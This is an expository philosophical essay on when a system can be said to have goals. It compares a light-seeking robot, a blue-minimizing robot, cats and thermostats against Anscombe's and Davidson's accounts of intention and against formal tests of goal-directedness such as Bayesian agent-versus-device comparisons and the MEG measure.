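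We can say that the robot has the goal of equal readings and succeeds, or that it has the goal of facing the light and fails because of the film. We have no way to tell the robot about the film, and nothing it does later will favour one description over the other. If we tell a hunter that his sights are bent, he will allow for them, which shows that he was aiming at the stag. People who prefer the second description of the robot are relying on what it was built for, or on how it behaves in conditions they regard as normal.

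Other descriptions can't be separated even by changing the robot's sensors. The robot has only two photocells, so whenever it turns toward the side with the higher reading, it also turns away from the side with the lower one. No test of the steering could show that it seeks light rather than avoids the dark. By contrast, if a lamp is bolted to the east wall, then even if nobody ever moves it, moving it would show whether the robot was following the lamp or the wall.

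A person can intend to do something under one description and not another, even when the two descriptions always apply together. A child can set out to draw a triangle with three equal sides without thinking about its angles, although a triangle with equal sides always has equal angles. If we ask the child what she was trying to draw, her answer can pick out one description. Nothing in the robot corresponds to her answer, so we can reasonably treat "toward the brighter side" and "away from the darker side" as two ways of stating one goal. The procedure can therefore narrow the robot's goal down to a group of equivalent descriptions, but not to a single one.

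### The blue-minimizing robot

Someone who infers a device's goal from only a few tests may have to revise it after the next one. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) illustrates this with a thought experiment. The robot has a camera and a laser. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around and measures the colours in the picture. If the amount of blue passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires its laser at the blue area and then continues. Anyone watching would call it a blue-minimizer, a machine whose goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

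Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector creates a hologram of a blue object. Every time the robot enters the room, it ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, to no effect. He also imagines fitting the robot with a lens that makes yellow things look blue. The robot now shoots yellow things, and it doesn't resist the lens or correct for it. Alexander concludes that the robot isn't minimizing anything. He calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning that it runs its program rather than choosing the action that would lead to the best result by some measure. If blue-minimization was ever a goal, he says, it was the goal of the people who had the robot built.

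Like the mirror and the film, the hologram and the lens show that "destroys blue objects" was the wrong description, since in both cases the robot fires at whatever its camera registers as blue. Alexander expects this reply and objects that revising the goal to fit each failure is like overfitting a curve, drawing a line so wiggly that it passes through every point and predicts nothing. This is a good objection to a list of exceptions, since "minimizes blue, except in holograms" does not predict what will happen with the lens. But "fires at whatever registers as blue" covers both cases and also makes the new prediction that a smear of blue paint on the lens should make the robot fire wherever it looks.

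The failures show that the observer named the wrong goal, but the robot may still have another. That depends on whether it corrects itself, and Alexander's robot hardly does. Its program never compares one sweep with the last, never adjusts its aim after a miss and never goes back for something it has passed. If someone knocked the laser three degrees out of line, it would miss by three degrees every time. The robot will fire again if a blue object survives a shot and is still in view at the next sweep, so an engineer who works on thermostats might say that it is bringing the amount of blue in the picture down to zero, but I would say that it has a goal only in a very weak sense.

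The two-wheeled robot is a better candidate, because each turn changes the light readings that control the next one. If its right motor weakens and runs a tenth slower than it should, the robot will settle on a heading with the lamp slightly to its left, but it will still return to that heading after a knock.

Alexander's argument assumes a stricter standard: a robot that really had the goal of reducing blue would attack the projector and correct for the lens. The two-wheeled robot fails that standard too, since it does nothing about the film on its photocell. The standard marks a real difference between the robot and a person, who will clean their glasses if they want to read. But it applies to systems that can work out what is preventing a result, so it doesn't show that a simpler system has no goal in the thin sense.

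Even if a robot worked out the consequences of its actions, its goal could still be in doubt. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai imagines a robot that behaves like Alexander's but predicts the effects of its shots, using a model in which the world is a flat grid of coloured cells. He asks what this robot "actually wants", given that the world isn't a grid. One reply is that we can ask people what they want as well as watch what they do. Anscombe made a question of that kind the test of intentional action.

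### What Anscombe and Davidson require

Anscombe, quoted in O'Brien's *Actions and questions*, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, namely the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. If someone knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump, he can say why it happened, but he has given a cause of his movement, not a reason for it. "For no particular reason" is still an acceptable answer, though, because a person who says this accepts that the question applies.

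The question doesn't apply if people are unaware of what they are doing, or if they know it only by observation. Anscombe thinks people normally know what they are doing on purpose without having to look. A man filling a cistern doesn't find this out by watching his arm. But knowing about a movement without observation isn't enough to make it intentional. People can tell without looking that their bodies jerked as they fell asleep, but the jerk is involuntary, and they can't tell what caused it without observation.

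The robot fails both parts of this test. It can't answer the question or reject it, and it has no knowledge of its turning, with or without observation. Adding a screen that displayed "turning toward the light" whenever the right wheel ran faster wouldn't help. The screen would only indicate what the wheels were doing, as a speedometer does, and couldn't answer a question about what the turn was for.

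Alexander also describes a version of the robot with an added module that has human-level intelligence. The module has no access to the robot's program and can learn about the robot only by watching what it does. It may conclude that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue, and be horrified when the lens makes the robot shoot yellow things. The module could presumably understand the question "Why are you shooting that?" and reply in good English. But it knows about the shooting only by observation, so in Anscombe's sense the question doesn't apply. On her account, then, intelligence and speech are not enough for intentional action if they play no part in producing the movement.

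In Davidson's test, the action must be caused by a *primary reason*, his term for a *pro attitude* combined with a belief. A pro attitude is any favourable attitude toward actions of some type, from a lifelong principle to a passing urge, and the belief is that the action is of that type. Someone can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason, so Davidson thinks that the "because" in "he did it because he wanted the light on" has to be causal.

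The desire and belief must also cause the action in the right way. Suppose a man wants to wake his sister and believes that dropping a plate would do it. The thought makes him so nervous that the plate slips from his hand. His desire and belief caused the plate to fall, but he didn't drop it on purpose. In 1963 Davidson hoped that someone could state sufficient conditions for an action to be intentional. By 1973 he had concluded that nobody could do so without using the notion of intention. His theory therefore gives some necessary conditions but no complete test, even for people.

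The robot already fails the necessary conditions, because its higher left reading and crossed wiring don't work as a belief that the light is on the left and a desire to face it. Beliefs and desires can combine in different ways. Someone who believes that the light is on the left will turn left if she wants to read and right if she wants to sleep. In the robot, the voltage that registers the light also speeds up the wheel, and there is no separate desire that could combine with it to produce a different turn. Davidson's own requirements are stricter. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) explains that he requires an agent to have the concepts of truth and falsity as well as language. The robot has no concept of being mistaken, though an observer may say that it has made a mistake when it drives at the mirror.

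For Davidson, people can do something unintentionally only because what they do is intentional under some other description. If the robot's movement isn't intentional under any description, then draining the battery just happens as the robot moves. The robot doesn't do it by accident, the way the man alerts the prowler by accident. So on Davidson's theory, the robot's movements are not intentional relative to a functional description. They are still *goal-directed* under one description and not under others, as the tests with the lamp and the mirror show.

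### The cat and the robot

Anscombe thought that animals have intentions although they can't express them, so the robot's inability to talk isn't enough to show that it fails. Aucouturier (2021) quotes her remark that a cat's movements in stalking a bird are no more an expression of intention than a car's stalling is an expression of its being about to stop. A human observer has to supply the description. Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, quotes her explanation of what justifies it. We say that the cat is stalking a bird *in* crouching and slinking along, and "stalking a bird" is a wider description of those same movements. We also rely on the cat's perception of the bird and on what the cat does if it catches the bird.

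The robot has part of this. When it speeds up its right wheel, we can say it is turning toward the light, and its light readings guide the turn. But its behavior at the lamp doesn't strengthen the case for intention, because it just keeps pushing, whereas a cat that catches a bird stops stalking it and does something else with it.

Marcus compares the cat with the right ventricle of the heart. The ventricle's job is to pump blood to the lungs, and it fails if it doesn't, but nobody thinks it intends to. He says the difference is that perception guides the cat, and that the cat adopts different means as the situation changes. It slinks instead of scrambling, and it takes a route that keeps it out of the bird's sight. He infers that the cat must know it is stalking, because it slinks and chooses its route in light of that fact.

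The inference is doubtful. Someone could give the robot a switch that halved its speed whenever it was heading toward a light. It would then move slowly because it was approaching a light, but nobody would say that it knew what it was doing. The cat's ability to change how it pursues a goal is better evidence that it differs from the robot. A cat may well try to go around a sheet of glass that would stop the robot.

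Marcus also thinks that people, unlike cats, can decide to catch a mouse and then do nothing about it until next week. A cat's aim exists only in what the cat is doing, even if that is only waiting or struggling against someone holding it. He accepts that some animals may turn out to be more like people in this respect.

These comparisons suggest three kinds of purposive behaviour: goal-directed movement, action guided by perception, and action for reasons the agent understands. The table shows how the robot, the cat and the man at the pump differ.

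| | Robot: goal-directed movement | Cat: action guided by perception | Man at the pump: action for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects its course after a disturbance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes its means to suit the situation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can give its reason for acting | No | No | Yes |
| Can form an intention now and act on it later | No | No | Yes |

The robot's place in the table depends on how strictly we define perception. The robot perceives the light and acts by the modest criteria that distinguish a turn produced by its wiring from movement caused by a kick. But its light readings can only change how fast each wheel turns, while what the cat sees affects which of several things it does to get the bird. The robot fails Anscombe's and Davidson's tests, but it may still be an agent in a broader sense.

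To be more like the cat, the robot would need at least two ways of reaching the light and a way to switch when one wasn't working. It would also need to keep pursuing the light for a while after an obstacle hid it. The present wiring can't do this, because once both photocells read zero, nothing in the circuit depends on where the lamp was. An engineer could add these abilities without teaching the robot any language. Giving reasons would take much more, since the robot would need to know what it was doing without observing itself, and that knowledge would have to help produce the movement.

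## Testing a goal description against a mechanical one

Moving the lamp or screening it off shows which goal best fits the robot's steering. But if we compare only goals, one will always fit best, even for something that has no goal. We also need to compare the best-fitting goal with a mechanical description of how the robot reacts to what it senses. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) show how to do this with probabilities. They take a record of what a system sensed and did, then calculate how probable that record would be if the system followed a mechanical rule and how probable it would be if the system pursued a goal. These two kinds of description are their versions of Dennett's physical and intentional stances.

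### Rules and goal-seekers

In this test, a mechanical rule links situations directly to actions, as in "when the left side is brighter, turn left". A goal description names an outcome instead, and we use it to predict that the system will take whichever action would best achieve that outcome from where the system is now.

Nobody knows beforehand which rule or goal to try, so the test uses one *mixture* of rules and one of goals. Each is a weighted average of many candidates' predictions. If a candidate with a tenth of the weight gives the record a probability of one half, it adds one twentieth to the mixture's total. A mixture therefore predicts well if any of its candidates does, although the weight on candidates that predict poorly adds little to the total.

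The test allows goal-seekers to make mistakes, since otherwise a single wrong turn would rule out a goal for good. Each goal-seeker takes the best action except in some proportion of cases, its error rate, and the test averages over all error rates from 0 to 1. When there are only two possible actions and one of them is best, the average comes to

G = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

Here G is the probability of the record given the goal, T is the number of actions in the record, k is the number of those actions that were best for the goal, and C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of T. The formula divides the probability evenly among the T + 1 possible scores, then divides each score's share evenly among the orders in which the system could have got that score.

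The mechanical mixture uses the same formula once for each situation. A rule can produce different behaviour in different situations, so the test treats the chance of a left turn in each one as a separate unknown. If a situation came up n times and the system turned left m times, it contributes 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, m)]. Multiplying the contributions gives M, the probability of the record given a mechanical rule.

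Orseau and colleagues start by giving the two mixtures equal prior probabilities of one half. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

probability of the goal description = G / (G + M)

If G is three times M, for example, the goal description has a probability of 0.75. Orseau and colleagues call this probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. They hold that we can describe any physical system in either way, so the 0.75 is not the probability that a goal is hidden inside the system.

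### Balloons and walls

One trial of the test used a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells with walls between some of them. A triangle moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and four coloured balloons stay in fixed places. The experimenter chooses the triangle's path, and that path is the only evidence used in the test. The goal mixture contained four goals, one for each balloon. The mechanical mixture covered every rule that picks the next move from the last move and the kind of cell straight ahead. There are 24 combinations of last move and cell type, so more than a hundred trillion rules are possible, even before allowing for errors.

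The table gives the results as negative log likelihoods. Each is the natural logarithm of the probability a description assigns to the recorded path, with the minus sign removed. A lower number means a better prediction, and each extra unit means the description made the path about 2.7 times less probable.

| Path of the triangle | Mechanical rules | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
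| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means that the goal mixture made the path more than 900 times as probable as the mechanical mixture did. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the goal description still fit much better because few paths would have reached the balloon.

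Guessing each move at random would score about 34.7 over 25 steps, which is better than the four goals did on the circling path. On the random path, guessing would score about 138.6, better than both mixtures. The test still gave the mechanical description a probability of 0.92 there, because it compares only two predictors, both bad, and the rules were slightly less bad. That figure therefore isn't evidence of a mechanism behind the random moves.

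In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The negative log likelihood was 92.14 for a description with fixed goals and 64.49 for mechanical rules. The goal description's figure fell to 30.30 when Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional goal switches that became less likely over time. Similarly, if someone turns up the loudspeaker halfway through a run, the robot swings away from the lamp, and a fixed-goal description will fit badly from then on. An observer could improve the fit by saying that the robot switched from seeking the light to fleeing the noise, but a fair comparison would also have to give the mechanical rules information about the noise.

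In the path most like the robot's behaviour, the triangle turns whenever it meets a wall. A simple rule about turning predicts this path, and the test gave the mechanical description a probability of 1.00 after rounding, though one might also say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. The robot also reacts to whatever its sensors register at the moment, so one might expect the same result for it.

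There are two reasons to hesitate. Avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the test compared the turning rule only with the goals of reaching the balloons, which nobody would have suggested for that path. And being reactive doesn't by itself favour the mechanical description, because the choice depends on how simply each description predicts the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network takes in the board position and outputs a move, and it plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

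### The robot's twenty turns

Suppose an observer watches the robot make 20 turns in a silent room. The left side is brighter for 10 of them and the right side for the other 10. The robot turns toward the lamp 19 times. On the other turn, the lamp is on its left, but a wheel slips and the robot turns right.

If the goal is to reach the lamp, the best turn is always the one toward it, so T is 20 and k is 19. There are 20 places in the record where the one mistake could have come, so

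G = 1/21 × 1/20 = 1/420

The mechanical mixture treats "left side brighter" and "right side brighter" as separate situations. The robot turned right all 10 times when the right side was brighter, which contributes 1/11. When the left side was brighter it turned left 9 times out of 10, which contributes 1/11 × 1/10, or 1/110. So

M = 1/11 × 1/110 = 1/1210

The goal description therefore has a probability of (1/420) / (1/420 + 1/1210), or about 0.74. It is more probable because it has only one unknown, the robot's overall error rate, while the mechanical mixture has two. The mechanical mixture also has to include rules the robot plainly doesn't follow, such as always turning left or always turning away from the brighter side, because it doesn't specify in advance which way the robot will turn.

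So far the observer has considered only one goal, which happens to be a good one. Now suppose there are four equally weighted candidates: reaching the lamp, and reaching each of three other objects around the room. For each of those three objects, 10 of the 20 turns happen to be in the best direction. A goal that fits only half the turns gives the record a probability of about one in 3.9 million, so these three add almost nothing to the mixture, but they take up three quarters of its weight. G falls from 1/420 to about a quarter of that, or 1/1680, and the probability of the goal description drops to about 0.42. The robot did exactly the same thing in both cases, but the probability is lower in the second because the observer had less idea beforehand of what the robot might be seeking.

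This seems right if the observer didn't know where to look. A goal picked from many because it fits should count for less than one predicted in advance, because with enough candidates, one will fit almost any behavior. But the penalty is a fixed factor of four, so further evidence can outweigh it. If the robot makes 40 turns with one mistake on each side, the goal description recovers to 0.58 even with four candidates.

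The pattern of the mistakes also matters. Suppose we put the grey film back over the left photocell, and the robot turns the wrong way in 6 of the 10 cases where the lamp is on its left, but never when it is on the right. With the lamp as the only candidate goal, G is 1/813,960 and M is 1/25,410, so the goal description falls to 0.03. In this test, a goal-seeker has the same error rate in every situation, which fits occasional slips but not a fault on one side. A person with one bad eye might make the same mistakes while looking for the lamp, and the test would then favour the mechanical description of the person too.

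### Why the thermostat is a borderline case

The calculation for one goal assumes that the observer knows where the lamp is, and so which turn is best. The mechanical mixture does not use this information. A fairer comparison would replace the mixture with the rule that the wiring actually follows, "turn toward the brighter side", with a single error rate for both sides. This rule also predicts 19 of the 20 turns correctly, so M becomes 1/420 as well and the probability of the goal description is exactly 0.5.

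We can describe a thermostat by the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" or by the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. Both descriptions also predict the same behaviour, at least in ordinary use. When the room is too cold, the rule requires heating, and heating best serves the goal. If we write down both descriptions in full and start with equal probabilities, watching the thermostat for another year won't favour either of them.

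Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that a goal description should group behaviour that no single mechanical description covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, set off by different sights and smells. A physiologist who traced the mechanism behind each of them would probably find nothing that they all shared and that the animal's other behaviour lacked. The description "it is looking for food" groups them together. The thermostat does only one thing to warm a room, and the mechanical rule already covers that, so a description of what the thermostat wants groups very little. The robot, too, has only one way of turning to a light. If it could also go round obstacles, or call for help when it got stuck, the list of rules would grow, but the description of its goal would stay the same length.

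Orseau and colleagues measure simplicity with a *Solomonoff prior*, which gives each description a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits when written as a computer program. A description that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. This prior makes it hard to favor a goal description over a mechanical one, because a mechanical description can be any program, including one that contains a general-purpose planner and a goal for it to pursue. The mechanical description of any purposeful system therefore never needs to be much longer than the goal plus the planner, and the planner's fixed extra length may matter little over a long record.

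One remedy is to penalise programs for running time as well as length, since planning takes a lot of computing. But the test doesn't penalise goal descriptions for planning time, so almost everything might then look like a goal-seeker. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. They don't derive that penalty from anything more basic, and an observer who chose a different one could classify a borderline case such as the thermostat either way. The choice would matter much less for a clear case, like the triangle that went straight to its balloon.

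### Measuring goals against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to something is justified when it helps predict behaviour. But the paper measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does, and doesn't compare it with a mechanical rule.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end. They first draw a causal model of what affects what. The position of the cheese affects which way the mouse goes, and both affect whether it gets the cheese. They then choose a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, here +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

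The next step is to work out what a mouse that wanted cheese would do. It might be good or bad at getting cheese, so they consider every level of success. For each level, they find the behaviour that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way, because anything less random would build in assumptions that the goal doesn't justify. For a single choice, this gives

probability of an action = exp(β × expected utility of the action) / sum of the same quantity over all actions

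The number β sets how reliably the mouse picks the better action. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes to choose the better action every time. The measure, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, uses whichever β predicts the mouse's real behaviour best:

MEG = average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 / number of actions)]

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of what the mouse does is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln(1/2), or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

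If we treat each of the robot's turns as a separate choice, with facing the lamp as the better outcome, 19 correct turns out of 20 give a MEG of 0.49. A thermostat that never made a mistake would reach 0.69. A thermostat therefore counts as clearly goal-directed on this measure, because the comparison includes no mechanical description that could do equally well. MEG can show that a system's behaviour serves an outcome far better than chance would, but it can't show that a goal description adds anything to a mechanical one.

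Some of the measure's other features fit the robot well. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any outcome that a system can't affect, so it is zero for facing the lamp when the robot is on a stand and its wheels, being in the air, can't turn it. MEG also gives the same score for reliably avoiding an outcome as for reliably achieving it, so the robot's avoidance of the loudspeaker counts as much as its pursuit of the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give avoidance a negative score instead.

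They also prove a theorem about intermediate steps. Suppose the robot's last turn tells us nothing more about whether it will reach the lamp once we know its position and heading. Then MEG for its position and heading must be at least as high as MEG for reaching the lamp. Anything that steers toward a distant result will therefore also seem to steer toward the steps on the way. This fits the conveyor belt example, which suggested that facing the lamp is a safer description of the robot's goal than reaching it, but the theorem would also hold for a system whose only goal was to reach the lamp.

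MEG also depends on the conditions under which we observe the system. If the lamp always stays at the east wall, "facing the east wall" will score as highly as "facing the lamp". MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work might use interventions, such as moving the lamp, to distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They begin with three variations on the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese, so no route is better than any other, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so it would behave the same whether or not it was trying to reach the cheese. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse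 whichever way it goes.

MEG is zero when the cheese is missing, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a footnote, but they claim that the measure is then too generous, because every system would count as directed at whatever it can't influence. They argue that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that case, so it doesn't prove that the mouse lacks the goal. This is true, but MacDermott and colleagues had already said that MEG measures evidence and that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. If we put the robot in a dark room with the lamp off, it drives straight ahead and its behaviour gives no evidence of a goal involving light, but its wiring hasn't changed and it will turn when the lamp comes on again.

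Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the stone may already fall under the theorem about outcomes that a system can't affect. They are less sure about the black hole, since the mouse does choose a direction and the answer seems to depend on what "affecting" the outcome means. But the formula gives an answer without defining that word. If both directions lead to the same utility, a mouse that wants the black hole has no reason to prefer either, so the prediction is the same as a random guess and MEG is zero. A different utility function, such as one that depends on how soon the mouse falls in, can give a different answer. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the result depends on how we set up the model, but the measure doesn't fail in the black hole case.

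Their question about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Does a tennis player want to win, or to win by a certain margin? We can always add another condition to a goal description and ask whether that was part of the system's goal too. For the robot, we might start with "facing the lamp", then add "by the shorter way round" or "within three seconds".

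An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues gives a partial answer. They simulated an agent that crosses a four-by-ten grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blows it toward the edge. They then made the goal easier by adding squares to it, and measured an agent that always acted optimally. Its MEG for the official goal fell because more routes led to success. But when they searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its route better than the official one.

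The measure gives the narrower goal a higher score because that goal predicts more, even though the agent's behaviour in this experiment was the best possible for the wider one. Scoring goals this way could also lead us to say that the robot wants to face the lamp by the shorter way round, when the shorter way is just what the wiring produces. If we count the robot's own movements as the outcome, any system that behaves predictably gets a perfect score for wanting to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving a system's actions out of the outcomes they test, and they mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

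Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that watch each other and choose at the same moment. Each mouse's choice depends on the other's, so the causal model contains a loop and the calculation no longer works. Methods from game theory can deal with some of these cases, but the computing needed soon becomes enormous. This is a serious problem for people, who try to guess what others expect them to do, but it would be less serious for two robots chasing lamps on each other's backs. Each robot would respond to where the other was a moment ago, so we could remove the loop by modeling their moves as a sequence in time.

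They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They don't object to using such measures in practice, provided that people state their assumptions and the setting is suitable. Orseau and colleagues, who called their probability subjective from the start, could accept most of this.

### Looking inside the system

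If behaviour leaves so much open, one might look for goals in the mechanism instead. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier to tell from a language model's internal activity whether its training had rewarded it at every step or only at a few, because they expected rarer rewards to require more far-sighted behaviour. The classifier also worked on models trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the training left a recognisable trace, but it doesn't establish that the models have goals. In a related test, Rajcic and Søgaard used classifiers to predict, from the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks, which of two tasks each network had been trained for. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that the same goal can exist in many different mechanisms, as it does in the robot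 with photocells and the robot with a camera, though they allow that a different kind of classifier might have succeeded.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes more limited use of internal states. An agent may miss its target because it is wrong about where things are, so the study extracts a map of the surroundings from the agent's internal activity and judges its moves by that map. It would be similarly useful to judge the robot with film over its photocell by its own readings, since it always turns toward the higher one, although two voltages contain very little information about its surroundings.

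*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to find out whether a system has a mechanism that stores its goal or only appears to have one. The thermostat's dial stores its target temperature, and we can turn the dial without changing the rest of the mechanism. The robot has no separate part that stores its goal. We can reverse its goal by uncrossing the wires from the photocells, but those wires are also how it steers.

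Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, ignore goals and ask how a system changes the information it receives. They distinguish three classes:

| Class | How input becomes output |
|---|---|
| I | Directly, with no memory |
| II | By a fixed rule that can include memory of past inputs |
| III | By a rule that itself changes in response to what the system has done |

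Under one proposal, only Class III systems can be agents, but not every Class III system is one. To show how the difference could be measured, the researchers simulated a thermostat and two versions of a *memristor*, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. One version was ordinary, and in the other, slow averages of its own activity adjusted how strongly it responded to its input.

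The thermostat's output followed its input immediately. The ordinary memristor's response depended on what had come before, but its plot of current against voltage kept retracing the same loop. The adjustable memristor traced a loop that drifted over time. Its sensitivity also changed when the input signal sped up, and the timing of its output drifted further out of step with the input. The measurements can therefore detect a rule that changes, but they don't provide evidence that agency depends on such a rule, because Kagan and colleagues built the three systems to belong to the three classes.

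Their treatment of the thermostat is confusing. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although these are ordinarily two names for the same thing. By their own definitions, it seems to belong in Class II. In Class I, one should be able to work out the input from the output, apart from noise, but knowing that the heating is on isn't enough to tell whether the room is at 12 degrees or 15. The thermostat in their simulation is even odder, because it switches on and off on a fixed schedule whatever its input, while a working thermostat responds to the temperature. This doesn't change their verdict, since the thermostat isn't in Class III on either reading.

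The robot isn't in Class III either. In a silent room it fits Class I exactly. If the left wheel runs at 0.130 metres per second, we can subtract the base speed of 0.05, divide by 0.02 and recover the right photocell's reading of 4. With the loudspeaker on, we can't recover all four sensor readings from two wheel speeds, but the robot still has no memory, and the values of *a* and *b* never change. By this criterion it can't be an agent, no matter how well a goal predicts its turns.

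Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour can mislead us about what is going on inside a system, and that most people wouldn't call a thermostat an agent. The first point is fair, but the second is only an intuition, and their criterion conflicts with other intuitions. AlphaGo's policy network has fixed weights while it plays, so it would fail the test, even though assuming that it wants to win is by far the simplest way to predict its moves. But an engineer could get the robot into Class III by adding a part that makes the photocells less sensitive after the motors have run fast for a while. The robot would then turn more gently toward the lamp late in a run than at the start, but it would be no better at getting past a sheet of glass.

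## Whether a goal that depends on a description is real

If the robot has the goal of facing the light only relative to some description of it, then a stone seems to have goals too. We can describe a stone on a hillside as trying to reach the valley, and it rolls down when someone pushes it. If it stops halfway, we can say its goal was to stop there. We choose the goal after seeing what happens, so nothing the stone does can prove us wrong. The triviality objection is that we learn nothing about the robot from a claim that is true of everything.

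The thin definition of a goal excludes this stone, because nothing corrects its path if it rolls off course. A stone in a hollow is harder to exclude. If someone pushes it up the side, it rolls back to the bottom, much as the robot turns back to the lamp after a knock. The push supplies the energy for the stone's return, whereas the robot's energy comes from its battery and the light only regulates it. But the thin definition doesn't mention energy, so we have to either add a condition to it or accept that the stone in the hollow has a goal.

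### A goal for every behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the objection a mathematical form. It describes a system only by its inputs and outputs. At each time step, the system receives one of a finite number of sensor readings and produces one of a finite number of actions. A *policy* specifies how likely each action is after every possible history of readings and actions. The robot's light readings and wheel speeds vary continuously, so we simplify the readings to "left brighter", "right brighter" or "level", and the actions to "turn left", "turn right" or "go straight". The robot's policy is to turn toward the brighter side, and to go straight when the reading is "level".

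They pair the policy with an imagined environment, called a *teleo-environment*. Like a room, it takes in the robot's actions and returns sensor readings. At some ticks it also produces a success signal, which the robot doesn't receive. The observer uses this signal to state the system's goal, which is to make it as likely as possible that the signal occurs at least once. A policy is *optimal* for an environment if no other policy makes success more likely. The observer may then treat the system as a rational agent that believes it is in that environment and wants to succeed there.

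The imagined environment need not resemble the real one. We can say the robot believes it is in an ordinary room and wants to reach the lamp. We can also say it wants darkness and believes that driving into a lamp puts it out. The robot's steering makes sense either way, because we can always make up for a strange goal by attributing a strange belief.

Every policy is optimal for some environment, because where success is impossible, all policies have zero probability of success. But a goal like that doesn't help us predict what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask which policies are *uniquely* optimal for some environment, so that anyone who knew the environment and its success signal could work out exactly what the system would do. They prove that these are all the deterministic policies, which leave nothing to chance, and only those.

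The proof is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). It gives each deterministic policy an environment with, in effect, the goal of following that policy. For the robot, the goal is to do exactly what its wiring does, and the environment works like this:

1. At every tick it supplies a sensor reading at random, so any situation can come up.
2. As long as every action so far has been the one that the wiring would produce, the success signal has a three-in-four chance of occurring at each tick.
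3. After any other action, the signal never occurs again.

The robot always follows its wiring, so the chance that it has not succeeded after n ticks is (1/4)^n. This shrinks toward zero, so the robot is certain to succeed eventually. A second robot might behave the same way but turn the wrong way at the tenth tick. The probability that no signal has occurred by then is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million, and after the wrong turn none ever will. Its probability of success is therefore about one in a million short of certainty. A later or rarer mistake would reduce the probability of success by less, but would still reduce it, so the original policy is the only one that is certain to succeed.

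Any other chance between zero and one would work as well as three in four. If success were certain at the first tick, it wouldn't matter what the robot did afterwards, and many policies would tie. Similarly, the readings are random because if "right brighter" could never come up, two robots that would respond to it differently would do equally well.

A policy that involves chance can't be uniquely optimal, because it is equivalent to choosing among deterministic policies at random. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right, and turning left would succeed with probability 0.8 and turning right with probability 0.6. Tossing the coin succeeds with probability 0.7, so always turning left would be better. If both turns succeeded with probability 0.7, always turning left would do just as well as tossing the coin.

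McGregor and colleagues describe an exception that arises when we compare a system only with others that have the same limitations. A driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has passed any. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he stays on the motorway for ever. If he turns off with probability p at each exit, his chance of leaving at the second is (1 − p) × p. This is greatest when p is one half, so the best policy for a driver with no memory is to toss a coin at every exit.

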